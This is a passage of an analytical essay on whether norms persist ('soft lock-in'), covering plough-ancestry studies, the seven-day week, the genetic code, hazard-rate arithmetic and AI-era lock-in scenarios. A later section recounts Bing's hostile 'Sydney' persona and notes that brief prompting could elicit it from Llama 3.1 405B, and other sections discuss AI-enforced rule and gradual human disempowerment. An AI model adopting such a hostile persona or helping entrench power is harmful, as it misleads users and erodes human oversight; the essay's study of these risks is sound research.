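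This part of the study bears most directly on soft lock-in, because a law in the parents' country cannot stop their daughter from taking a job in the United States. Her relatives can still disapprove, and Alesina and colleagues accept that immigrants who live near each other may recreate some of the informal rules of home. Immigrants also differ from the people who stayed behind. If they didn't, the 4.4 points would suggest that inherited beliefs account for roughly a third of the 12-point gap between countries.

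Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. In census data from eight countries, women from ethnic groups that had used the plough were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. Mongolia and the Philippines showed no clear difference. In separate surveys, people in districts with more plough ancestry held less equal views about gender than others in their country, but women there were about as likely to work as women elsewhere in the country.

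### When neighbouring places resemble each other

Studies of this kind often report extremely strong results. According to the economist Morgan Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020), 14 of 25 had results that chance should produce less than one time in 1,000. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly argued that much of this apparent certainty may come from geography.

Suppose there are four valleys with five villages in each. Long ago, two of the valleys used ploughs and two used hoes. Today each valley has a favourite drink, tea or coffee, which was settled by chance and is shared by all five villages because they copy each other. An economist finds that every plough village drinks tea and every hoe village drinks coffee. There are only four independent outcomes, one per valley, so the chance of a perfect match in either direction is 2 in 16, or one in eight. If the economist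 treats the 20 villages as independent, each valley is counted five times and the chance appears to be about one in 524,000.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed the same effect on a larger scale. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two sets of values came from unrelated random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In one example, the usual formula put the odds of so strong a correlation at one in 10,000, but 10% of their simulations produced one at least as strong.

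### What happened to the plough result

Conley and Kelly retested one leading result from each of 30 studies, including a comparison between countries from the plough study. They also created artificial plough histories that were as geographically clustered as the real one but had no connection to women's work. About 5% of these should have appeared to have a statistically significant effect, but 30% did under the original method.

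| How the test allowed for geography | Chance of so strong a result if the plough had no effect |
|---|---|
| Original method | below 0.1% |
| Original method, judged against the invented histories | 3.3% |
| World region and distance from the equator added | 4.5% |
| The same, judged against the invented histories | 8.5% |
| A flexible pattern of location added instead | 18 to 28% |

The real plough history predicted gender norms better than most of the invented ones, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the test fully accounted for location. Only two of the 30 studies had results that stayed significant at the usual 5% level.

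Alesina and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Their estimates changed little when they left out Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, or compared countries only within the same continent. This makes it less likely that the result is just a contrast between Europe and Africa, but it doesn't rule out an effect from smaller groups of similar neighbours.

The test may also be too strict. Location alone accounts for about 74% of the variation in ancestral plough use, so removing its influence leaves little variation to study. If ploughing spread from neighbour to neighbour and changed beliefs as it went, removing the influence of location also removes part of the real effect. Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove any study, and that a real effect may exist but "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

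They did not retest the comparison of immigrants' daughters. That comparison avoids some problems because the women live in one country, but Kelly's criticism still partly applies. The largest sample includes 57,138 women but provides much less evidence than that many independent observations would, because plough ancestry varies only by parents' country, and neighbouring countries tend to have similar histories.

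Other reviewers are more favourable to this kind of research. *Persistence* (2023) replicated and extended seven studies and found "moderate evidence" that events and values can affect people's descendants several generations later.

A result about antisemitism held up better. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns where people had attacked Jews after the Black Death supported the Nazis more nearly 600 years later. In Conley and Kelly's tests, the chance of getting such a strong result if there were no real link rose only from 1.2% to 7%. But hostile preaching or laws could have renewed the prejudice in the meantime, so the correlation alone does not show that families and neighbours kept it alive without any authority's help.

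### Whether stable surroundings preserve traditions

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, asked why some societies keep their customs longer than others. They started from a theory in evolutionary anthropology, which implies that people will value tradition more if their ancestors' environment stayed similar from one generation to the next. For example, a farmer does well to sow when her grandmother did if the rains come at the same time every year, but if the climate keeps shifting, sowing on that date may ruin the crop, and she does better to watch the weather herself.

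According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers compared how much temperatures varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900 with survey answers about the importance of tradition and with the persistence of three cultural practices. People whose ancestors had lived through more climatic change cared less about tradition and had kept fewer of their old customs. The difference in attitudes also appeared between ethnic groups in the same country.

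The finding is plausible but not secure. In a replication with the same title as the original article, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) found several major inconsistencies between the article's description of its analysis and its code. A published correction fixed some of them. When the replicators made the code match the description, the relationship became "more nuanced". The result also depends on how a test accounts for geography. In Conley and Kelly's work, the chance of a result this strong if there were no real link was 1.1% with the original method, 28% with simple controls for location and 7% with flexible ones.

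If Giuliano and Nunn are right, a norm's survival depends partly on how much the world around it changes. This matters for arguments that advanced technology will reduce disruption. But their study covers changes in climate, and other upheavals can overturn a culture too. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2017), an earlier draft of the study, notes that culture did not persist in many cases and gives the Protestant Reformation as a well-studied example.

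### A lasting difference without a lasting norm

Past and present attitudes can be correlated across societies even if attitudes have changed greatly in all of them. Suppose that 10% of people in one country approve of married women having jobs, 20% in a second and 30% in a third. A century later, the figures are 70%, 75% and 80%. The correlation between the old and new figures is perfect, but the gap between the first and third countries has halved, and most people in all three now approve.

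Something like this happened with women's work, where the norm changed quickly but the difference between countries persisted. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labour force participation rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970. That 21-point rise is much larger than the 12-point gap between countries with and without plough ancestry. Yet Alesina and colleagues found a plough effect of similar size in data from the 1950s and 1960s.

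An old division of labour can later have the opposite effect. In the northeastern United States, women did relatively little farm work, which left them free to take jobs in the early factories.

The beliefs may also have lasted without a practical reason for less time than the plough's long history suggests. As long as people ploughed, men's advantage in the fields gave families a practical reason to keep dividing work as before. Most of the descriptions in the database date from the 19th century or the first half of the 20th, so in many families the beliefs have had to outlast the farming by only a few generations.

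The study of immigrants' daughters gives reasonable evidence that parents can pass on such beliefs after moving to a country with different laws and jobs. Whether the plough created those beliefs centuries ago is much less certain. Even if it did, the beliefs could be fading slowly rather than locked in. If each generation passed on 90% of a difference in beliefs, about 35% of it would remain after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, and only about 1.5% after 1,000 years. For even half of the difference to last 1,000 years, each generation would have to pass on more than 98% of it.

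## Why the seven-day week and the genetic code have lasted so long

People have kept the seven-day week for about 2,000 years, although no natural cycle requires it. Two revolutionary governments tried to replace it and gave up. The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells turn genes into proteins, has stayed mostly the same for over three billion years, according to *What Froze the Genetic Code?* (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017). Biologists have recently begun to rewrite the code.

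### Where the week came from

Unlike the day, month and year, the seven-day week doesn't correspond to any cycle of the Earth, moon or sun. Slate's *It's Time to Abolish the Week* (2014) traces weeks to the ancient Babylonians, who divided each lunar month into four parts, mostly of seven days. A lunar month lasts about 29.5 days, so some of its four weeks must be longer than seven days to stay in step with the moon. In *The Seven-Day Circle*, quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Why Can't We Get Rid of the 7-Day Week?*, the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel argues that societies needed a week of fixed length so that natural cycles would never interrupt their routines. According to Theosophy Northwest's *Book Review*, he traces the modern week to both the Jewish week, with its recurring Sabbath, and the astrological week, which assigns each day to a planet and probably dates from the 2nd century BC.

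The Romans already had an eight-day market week, which they had adopted from the Etruscans by the 6th century BC. They used it alongside the seven-day week for a time, but the eight-day week eventually disappeared. The seven-day week was familiar by about AD 150, when the Christian writer Justin Martyr described worship on the Day of the Sun, but the emperor Constantine made it official only in 321.

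Rome could change its week gradually because a person can follow two weekly cycles at once, just as a network can run both IPv4 and IPv6. According to IFLScience's *Why Are There Seven Days In A Week?*, the Balinese calendar has ten weeks of different lengths running at the same time.

Many other parts of the world had no cycle similar in length to the seven-day week until roughly 150 years ago, according to *We Live By a Unit of Time That Doesn't Make Sense* (2021), an article on the historian David Henkin. The week has lasted partly because people kept finding new uses for it. *Hebdomadal Form* describes how diary-keepers in places where the week was already old came to review their lives week by week as saints' days, market days and seasonal rhythms lost importance.

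### The French and Soviet replacements

In October 1793 revolutionary France adopted a calendar with months of three ten-day weeks. The last day of each week, the décadi, replaced Sunday as the day of rest. The reformers wanted the state to replace the Church in daily life, and in 1794 Maximilien Robespierre tried to introduce a state religion with worship on each décadi. Many people kept observing Sunday. According to the blog wiser today (2009), the project reached its height in 1798 and had almost vanished by the end of the century. Napoleon's government restored Sunday as the day of rest for officials in 1802, and a decree of September 1805 abolished the calendar from the start of 1806.

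The writer Witold Rybczynski (2008) thinks the décade would have failed even if the radicals had stayed in power, because it had no roots in people's culture. He contrasts it with the ten-hour day that France introduced at the same time, which ordinary people could ignore because few owned a clock.

In the autumn of 1929, the Soviet government introduced a five-day week so that factories could run without stopping. Each worker got one of the five days off, so about 80% of the staff were at work on any given day. But a husband and wife with randomly assigned days had a one in five chance of sharing a day off, and for three working members of a family the chance was one in 25. In 1931 the government changed to a six-day week with a common day off. It restored the seven-day week in June 1940, when it also lengthened the working day as war approached. Throughout these years people kept using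 the seven-day week for other purposes, and many in the countryside still rested on Sunday.

| Week | In force | Regular rest days a year | Shared day off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ten-day | 1793 to 1805 | about 36 | yes |
| Soviet five-day | 1929 to 1931 | about 72 | no |
| Soviet six-day | 1931 to 1940 | about 60 | yes |
| Seven-day, with one day off | before and after | 52 | yes |

People disliked these schemes for different reasons. The French one gave them less rest, and the Soviet five-day week gave them more rest but separated families and friends. The six-day week had neither drawback, and it lasted until the government wanted more work from everyone. Its end is therefore poor evidence that only a seven-day week can work.

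### How much of the week's hold is soft

Both governments enforced a rival week, and the old one survived for over a decade each time, so its persistence didn't depend on the state. But the state was never the old week's only source of authority. A priest could still tell his parishioners that it was a sin to miss mass on Sunday, even if he had little power to punish them. When parents taught their children to keep Sunday because they believed in it, they passed it on through social learning, which is soft. In religious families, religious authority and social learning are hard to separate.

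Today the week is probably kept in place more by the need to coordinate than by law. If every law on Sunday trading disappeared, schools, employers and sports leagues would still need a common timetable, and none of them would gain by adopting a different week alone. Coordination explains why people share a week, but not why it has seven days, which goes back to the Sabbath, the planets and the institutions that spread the seven-day week.

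Neither experiment lasted long enough to test what happens when people forget the old week. After 12 years in France and 11 in the Soviet Union, almost every adult had grown up with Sundays and could return to them without learning anything new. If a ten-day week had lasted 60 years, it might have been as hard to abolish as the seven-day week.

### How cells read three letters at a time

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. To make a protein, a cell reads a gene three bases at a time. Most of these three-base groups, called codons, specify one of the 20 amino acids that cells use to build proteins. The codon TCT, for example, specifies serine.

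The genetic code uses groups of three bases, called codons, which allow 64 combinations. Groups of two would allow only 16 (4 × 4), too few for 20 amino acids. Sixty-one codons specify amino acids and three mark the end of a protein, so most amino acids have several codons, including serine, which has six.

Small molecules called transfer RNAs translate codons into amino acids. One part of each molecule recognises a codon, and another part carries an amino acid. A cell whose transfer RNAs carried different amino acids would make different proteins from the same genes. Some biologists have proposed that each amino acid fits its codon chemically, in which case the code could hardly have been different. But Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, finds the evidence unconvincing, because experiments have shown a significant attraction of this kind for only five amino acids.

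### A frozen accident

Crick (1968) proposed in *The Origin of the Genetic Code* that the code is the same everywhere because changing it now would be lethal or at least very harmful. An ordinary mutation changes one gene, but changing what a codon stands for alters every protein whose gene contains it. If a codon occurs in 5,000 places and each altered place has a one in 1,000 chance of killing the cell, the cell would have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

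In Crick's account, the genetic code could change early on because the first cells probably used few amino acids and made crude proteins. A new amino acid could take over some of an existing one's codons if the benefit to at least one protein outweighed the harm to the others. This was most likely when the two amino acids were chemically similar. As cells came to depend on more proteins, and more finely tuned ones, each change to the code did more damage, until no further change was worthwhile. The code then froze as it was, which need not have been the best version. Crick complained that the theory was "too accommodating", since it could explain almost anything.

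The main rival explanation is that natural selection favoured this code because it limits the harm from errors. If a copying error turns TCT into TCC, the cell still adds serine. Other errors often lead to a similar amino acid. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, compared the natural code with randomly generated alternatives. When they allowed for the errors that cells are most likely to make in translation, only about one alternative in a million limited their effects better. They took this as evidence that selection had shaped the code.

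Crick had doubted that so small an advantage could have had much influence. Koonin accepts that the code limits errors very well but points out that it is far from the best possible. There are more than 10^84 possible codes, so even if only one in a million were better, there would be 10^78 better codes. He also thinks the code may limit errors as a by-product of how it grew. If new amino acids took over codons from similar amino acids, similar amino acids would end up with similar codons even without selection for that result. The two theories are therefore compatible, since the code could have become good at limiting errors and then frozen. American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* calls the genetic code the QWERTY keyboard of biology. The comparison fits here too, because QWERTY seems to have suited its first machine well.

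### Why there is only one code

Crick's argument explains why a genetic code stops changing, but not why all life shares one, since several codes could each have become fixed. He assumed that all life descends from a single population and admitted that he couldn't say clearly why other versions had not survived.

Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Collective evolution and the genetic code*, proposed an explanation that closely resembles a network effect. Early cells probably exchanged genes often, as many bacteria still do. A borrowed gene is most useful if the recipient reads it the same way the donor does, so cells with a common code had access to more useful genes than cells with a rare one. Cells with the common code adapted faster and took over other cells' habitats, which made their code more common still. On this theory, a code's success depended more on how common it was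 than on how good it was, although gene exchange could also spread improvements. Koonin reports that the number of different codes in their simulations grew when cells could not exchange genes, and that only a few survived when they could.

### How some organisms changed the code

The genetic code has exceptions, including one in human cells. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a small set of their own genes, in which TGA codes for the amino acid tryptophan instead of meaning "stop", as it does in the rest of the cell.

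A survey that Koonin cites lists 23 variant codes. None differs from the standard code by more than one or two reassignments, and these usually involve rare amino acids or stop codons. Most variants occur in mitochondria and similar structures, or in bacteria with very small genomes. This fits Crick's argument, because changing the meaning of a codon that occurs in a dozen places does far less damage than changing one that occurs in thousands.

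Biologists have proposed two ways through the dangerous middle stage. In one, the codon first falls out of use:

1. Mutations gradually replace a codon with others that have the same meaning, until none are left in the genome.
2. The cell loses the transfer RNA that reads the codon, which does no harm because the codon no longer occurs.
3. The codon later reappears through mutation, and an altered copy of another transfer RNA reads it as a different amino acid.

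In the other mechanism, the cell reads the codon both ways for a time, as Crick imagined for the early code. Mutations then remove the codon from places where the new meaning does harm. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* says there is still no consensus about which mechanisms produced the known variants. Koonin sees no evidence that any of the modern changes helped the organism. They probably happened by chance, in places where they did little harm.

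### Bacteria with 61 and 57 codons

Engineers have gone much further than these natural variants. Fredens, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, removed two of the six serine codons and one stop codon from a common gut bacterium, replacing each with another codon of the same meaning so that the proteins stayed the same. They designed a complete genome of four million bases, built it in 37 fragments and inserted these into living bacteria step by step. Only seven of the 18,214 changed positions needed a different replacement from the one planned. Some of these seven codons lay in stretches of DNA that also controlled a neighbouring gene.

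In 2025 researchers in the same laboratory removed seven codons (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*). The work took four years, partly because some genes overlap, so a change to one can ruin the other (Smithsonian magazine, *Scientists Rewrite the Genetic Code of E. Coli*).

| Strain | Codons left | Codons rewritten | Time to double in number |
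|---|---|---|---|
| Syn61 (2019) | 61 | 18,214 | 1.6 times as long as its parent strain |
| Syn57 (2025) | 57 | over 101,000 | 4 hours, against 1 hour for ordinary *E. coli* |

At the growth rates reported by Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times, one ordinary bacterium with enough food would have 4,096 descendants after 12 hours and one Syn57 bacterium would have eight, so Syn57 would have little chance in open competition. The researchers expect to make it grow faster. Its slow growth may come from faults in the rewritten genome rather than from the smaller code itself. In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, researchers rewrote several genes of an alga's chloroplast for a 51-codon scheme and saw no loss of fitness, but they changed only 17.6% of the codons that the full scheme would replace.

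Wesley Robertson, who led the work on Syn57, told Zimmer that its survival made him favour the frozen accident. Its survival shows that a cell can live with fewer than 64 codons. It is weaker evidence that the original assignments were accidental, because every codon left in Syn57 still has its old meaning. But the laboratory has given some of Syn61's spare codons new meanings, so those bacteria can make proteins containing amino acids that cells don't normally use.

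Evolution could hardly have made these changes in the same way, because every intermediate form would have had to survive and compete. Engineers can plan 100,000 changes together, test them in fragments and repair what fails, much as programmers do when they move old software to a new language. *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* describes this kind of lock-in as one where many connected parts have to change at once. Undirected mutation can almost never change them all together.

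Leaving the common genetic code can have advantages. A virus relies on its host to read its genes, so a bacterium with a different code can resist viruses that infect its relatives. The different code would also make it harder for an engineered gene to spread to wild bacteria.

### The weeks and codes that disappeared

I chose the week and the code because they lasted, so they are a biased sample. If 1,000 conventions each had a 50% chance of surviving any given century, about one would last 1,000 years by luck. Anyone who studied only that one could easily find a reason for its success, even though it was no sturdier than the rest.

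The weeks that died out show that a shared timetable was not enough to make a week permanent. Slate lists weeks of three to ten days in other societies, including a ten-day week that China, Japan and Korea used for centuries. The Roman eight-day week also coordinated markets and had the backing of an established state, but it fell out of use after at least 700 years.

Lost codes are harder to study because they left no known descendants. Early life probably used many versions before the standard one, according to the simulation study *The Role of Mutations, Addition of Amino Acids*. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* describes survivorship bias as an unavoidable risk of Crick's method of reasoning back from the surviving code.

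Even without that bias, the code would be a poor guide to how long human conventions can last. Misreading thousands of codons usually kills a cell, whereas keeping a different week makes a person miss appointments. Cells also cannot coordinate a change for a set date, as railway companies did in 1886. A cell inherits the machinery that reads the code directly from its parent, and changing the code can require rewriting 100,000 codons. Children have to learn the days of the week from other people, so the week could disappear within a few generations if people stopped teaching it.

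## Whether soft lock-in could last for thousands of years or more

A norm's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. A norm with a constant hazard rate of about 0.07% has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. An even chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a constant rate of about 0.007%.

| Hazard rate per year | Time with an even chance of survival | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
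|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | about 69,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Nobody knows the hazard rate of a real norm, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than an average rate would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a norm's hazard rate is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. The norm then has about a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 0.001%. Using the average rate of 0.9% would give a chance of about 0.01%, which is over 800 times too small. The chance of such long survival therefore depends mostly on whether any soft mechanism could ever reach so low a rate.

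### What a long past says about the future

If the norm in this example survives for 300 years, the chance that it has the low rate rises from 10% to 69%, because a norm with the high rate would probably have ended by then. Old norms therefore tend to be more durable than new ones, even if no individual norm becomes more durable with age.

Lindy's law is the observation that the longer something that doesn't physically wear out, such as a technology, has lasted, the longer it tends to keep lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long signals from alien technology might last, expresses this as an expected remaining life proportional to present age. If the two are equal, the hazard rate is 2 divided by the age. The seven-day week, which is about 2,000 years old, would then have a hazard rate of 0.1% per year and a 44% chance of lasting another 1,000 years.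 Under Gott's rule, a similar formula with a hazard rate of 1 divided by the age, the chance would be 67%.

Both rules use only a thing's age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that people usually know more than that. For example, a new play first has to survive its reviews and the producer's impatience and then, if it succeeds, the slower changes in taste that come with a new generation. A norm that has lasted 2,000 years has survived many challenges, but none involved advanced AI.

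A custom's chance of lasting also depends on whether its hazard rate falls with age. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) uses a formula in which the rate can rise, stay constant or fall. Suppose a custom has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 4% with one falling rate that the formula allows, 0.005% with a constant rate, and practically zero with a rising rate.

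### Why change could slow down

In his essay for Forethought, William MacAskill gives reasons to expect the rate of change to fall. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. In the past, people who wanted to preserve their society died and could not choose the values of those who came after them. Inventions, natural disasters, rebels and foreign rivals also upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.

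Some of his mechanisms need a person or institution that wants control, but others could work without one.

| Mechanism | Does it need someone who wants control? | How it could make norms last |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Yes | An AI enforces the rules, and stored copies of the original AI check that it has not changed |
| Rulers who never die | Yes | The same people stay in power with the same values |
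| One dominant world power | Usually | No outside rival puts pressure on it to change |
| Designed successors | No | Each generation creates beings that share its norms |
| Self-modification | No | People make their own beliefs unshakeable, perhaps under social pressure |
| Technological maturity | No | No major inventions are left to disrupt old arrangements |
| Strong defences | No central controller | Each group keeps what it first acquired because attacks fail |

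Technological maturity is a hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. It would help soft lock-in last by removing reasons to change. Railways converted their gauges because they wanted trains to run through onto other lines, and engineers designed IPv6 because internet addresses were running out. If no better standard or new need ever appeared, people might keep an old standard even if replacing it took no effort.

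MacAskill also expects advanced technology to predict and manage floods, droughts and disease. A disputed study by Giuliano and Nunn suggests that people value tradition more when their surroundings stay stable. If so, fewer of these shocks could make norms easier to pass on.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky adds that many governments now change things to improve people's lives, and that more of them may prefer to keep things as they are if there is less left to improve. But he describes his discussion of lock-in as under-developed. MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century. This estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model.

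### Successors that share their makers' norms

Designed successors are the clearest of these mechanisms for making a norm very stable without a ruler. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. Suppose most couples choose children who are slightly more likely to agree with them about family life. Each generation would then have fewer dissenters than the last, even though no couple is trying to control society.

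He connects this to the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs its children to agree with it could lose an important source of progress.

The copying would have to be extremely accurate. If AI systems replaced one another every year, each would have to pass on 99.93% of a difference in beliefs for half of that difference to remain after 1,000 years. Each human generation would have to pass on about 98%. More accurate copying may therefore not make a norm last longer if there are also many more generations.

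Digital systems can also repair copying errors. Karnofsky describes making several copies of anything important so that any change can be undone. Suppose a norm is stored in five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of an error in any year. Every year, an engineer compares them and restores the version that most share. The original is lost only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.001%, the same as the very low rate in the earlier example.

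A system that deliberately undoes every change is enforced lock-in, since it also undoes changes that people want. Social learning has only a weak form of error correction. Neighbours may correct a child who gets a custom wrong, but they compare her behaviour with their own rather than with a stored original, so if the whole village gradually changes the custom, the villagers may not notice.

### How soft lock-in could become enforced

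MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short hold on power becomes permanent. A world government might first make itself very likely to stay in power for 10 years. It could use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on.

Seven such periods add up to 1,270 years. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each one, it has a 48% chance of lasting that long. If it instead faced a 10% risk of losing power every decade, its chance would be about one in 650,000. The process works only if each period of power makes a longer one possible.

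Soft lock-in could keep a norm in place until someone is able to enforce it. A norm with a 1% chance of ending each year has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years, but an 82% chance of lasting 20. Suppose most AI models give the same advice on raising children because their developers used similar training text, and parents come to take this advice for granted. A government that sets up AI-run family courts might then write that advice into the courts' permanent rules with little debate. Parents who had been free to ignore the advice would then have to overcome an institution designed to resist change in order to change it.

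Even a small chance that soft lock-in will later be enforced matters over long periods. For example, a norm might have a 1% chance of ending each year. If it lasts 20 years, it might then have a 5% chance of becoming an AI-enforced rule, with only a 0.001% chance of ending each year. The norm's overall chance of lasting 10,000 years would be almost 4%, compared with practically zero under soft lock-in alone.

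People may also turn to enforcement when they see a norm weakening. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values unprotected can seem reckless to someone who fears what might replace them. He suggests that the founders of the United States may already have started such a process. Their liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for about 250 years, partly because they wrote them into the Constitution. These values could last much longer if the country is first to build superintelligent AI and if AI-enforced institutions adopt them.

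Power can become entrenched in a similar way without anyone planning it. Alfie Lamerton's *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about the work of Formation Research, describes how automation could shift income from workers to AI companies. The companies could use the money to gain political influence and then shape regulation to protect the position they had gained through the market. Lamerton calls the post's ideas slightly outdated and doesn't estimate how likely this is.

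Karnofsky argues that open societies get more and more chances to choose lock-in as time passes, whereas a society that has chosen it may never reverse the decision. If an open society had a 0.1% chance each year of choosing permanent lock-in, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. But this calculation assumes that lock-in is never reversed. If locked-in societies also had a 0.1% chance each year of opening up again, only about half of all societies would be locked in at any one time in the long run.

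### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove a natural limit on harmful norms. Until now, every belief and practice has needed people to carry it, so practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems create, recommend and consume much of a culture's material, a harmful norm could keep spreading even as its followers suffer or become fewer.

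An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so later models learned from these texts. A few lines of prompting could easily lead Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, into similar behaviour. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can outlast the product it came from, but also that developers can suppress a pattern they notice and dislike.

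Kulveit and colleagues also expect a network effect. As more entertainment, conversation and news passes through AI, people who avoid AI will miss more of their own culture. People may eventually need AI to access some parts of it, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. This could keep people dependent on AI without any law requiring them to use it.

But the culture's content would keep changing despite such dependence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, for instance by quickly finding messages that exploit people's weaknesses. People's loss of influence over that change might become permanent, though. The researchers compare this loss to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider reach than before.

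*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. But AI systems need electricity, new chips and repairs, which a declining society might fail to provide. The loss of human influence could then be temporary, unless AI systems had also taken over this work.

### Whether effects wash out

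In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably expect anything we can do today to have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He is criticising longtermists, who think such distant effects should influence our decisions. He asks readers to imagine a 50% chance each century that something breaks the chain of events leading from an action to its intended result. At that rate, the chain has only about a 0.1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

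However, Schwitzgebel's argument is about periods of a billion years, and he accepts that some actions today might have predictable effects in 1,000 years. He is more doubtful about binding creative future generations to present values. A society that could not change its rules might also fail to deal with a problem its founders had not foreseen, so rigid rules could shorten its life.

Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad separates the objection to longtermism that effects may fade away from the objection that they may last but be impossible to predict. Only fading is evidence against lock-in, because a norm might last 10,000 years even though nobody today could tell whether it would do more good or harm.

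MacAskill replies that people who make the wash-out objection often exempt human extinction, because it seems certain to have permanent effects. But if humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives on Earth in the distant future. Judging whether that is good requires comparing one possible civilisation with another, as does judging the long-term effects of a norm. This reply shows that extinction is less of a special case than it seems, but it doesn't show that any particular norm will last.

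### Dissenters and rivals

Under soft lock-in, nobody stops dissenters from leaving, and a small group that leaves can grow. In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that the Amish and the Haredim, two strict religious groups with many children, have been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, a group of one million would grow to 8 billion in about 260 years. Its birth rate would have to stay high and its children would have to stay in the group, and neither is certain. But a norm that leads most people to have few children could lose its majority well before 1,000 years had passed.

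Competition between powerful groups could also prevent lock-in. A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of MacAskill's essay, objected that several immortal rulers with different values might fight or compete, which would bring back natural selection. Karnofsky likewise thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove.

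He suggests three ways it might end. The first country with very advanced AI could gain an overwhelming lead, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. All three would protect societies from outside attack, but none would stop people within those societies from changing their minds. They therefore help enforced lock-in more than soft lock-in.

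Competition could also produce soft lock-in. In one possible future Karnofsky describes, the most ambitious and hardest-working digital beings take over most of the galaxy because any society that relaxes loses ground to its rivals. All of these societies might prefer more leisure, but unlike the friends on the messaging app, one that broke away alone might not survive.

If technology keeps improving, a standard that people keep only because changing it takes too much work is unlikely to last thousands of years, because changing it should get easier. AI already helps companies translate old software, and biologists have rewritten a bacterium's genetic code. The same tools can make an old standard easier to maintain, as they do for COBOL, but that helps only while people still want to keep it. Norms that people value could last longer, since nobody would use the tools to replace them.

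### Cultures that drift instead of freezing

Hanson thinks the greater danger is that norms will change in harmful ways with nothing to correct them. He compares a culture to a car that leaves the road when it goes too fast for the driver to steer. Having many different groups, some of which fail while others succeed and spread, steers a culture. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains his view that selection between cultures matters more than change within one, just as selection between species matters more than selection within one.

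According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures about 300 years ago. War, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful customs, and neighbours replaced them. Nations then absorbed these cultures, and the elites of different nations came to share one world culture. Today cultures rarely die out, while activists and rapid economic growth keep changing their norms. Technology and business practices can still improve because firms can easily try different ones, but individuals find it much harder to vary shared norms.

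A simple calculation shows how much selection matters. Suppose a community starts at the level of trust in strangers that suits it best, and chance moves its trust up or down by 1 point each year. After 1,000 years its trust will typically be about 32 points away from the best level, and after 10,000 years about 100 points. But if selection also removes 1% of the gap each year, the gap will typically stay at about 7 points, however much time passes. In these terms, Hanson claims that the yearly steps have become larger and the correction weaker.

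His evidence is strongest for falling birth rates. He also mentions mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on medicine, but he is less confident about these, and they have other possible causes. A commenter on another of his posts, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, asked whether people today would be better off if culture had stopped changing in 1500. Many people then would have been horrified by women voting and owning land. A change that one generation considers harmful can look like progress to the next, but in both cases the norms have changed.

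Hanson and MacAskill predict different things partly because their arguments concern different conditions. Hanson describes a world in which technology and the economy are still changing quickly. MacAskill's argument applies most strongly after that change has slowed and people can design their successors. A uniform world culture could drift for centuries and then keep whatever values it held when its members became able to fix them.

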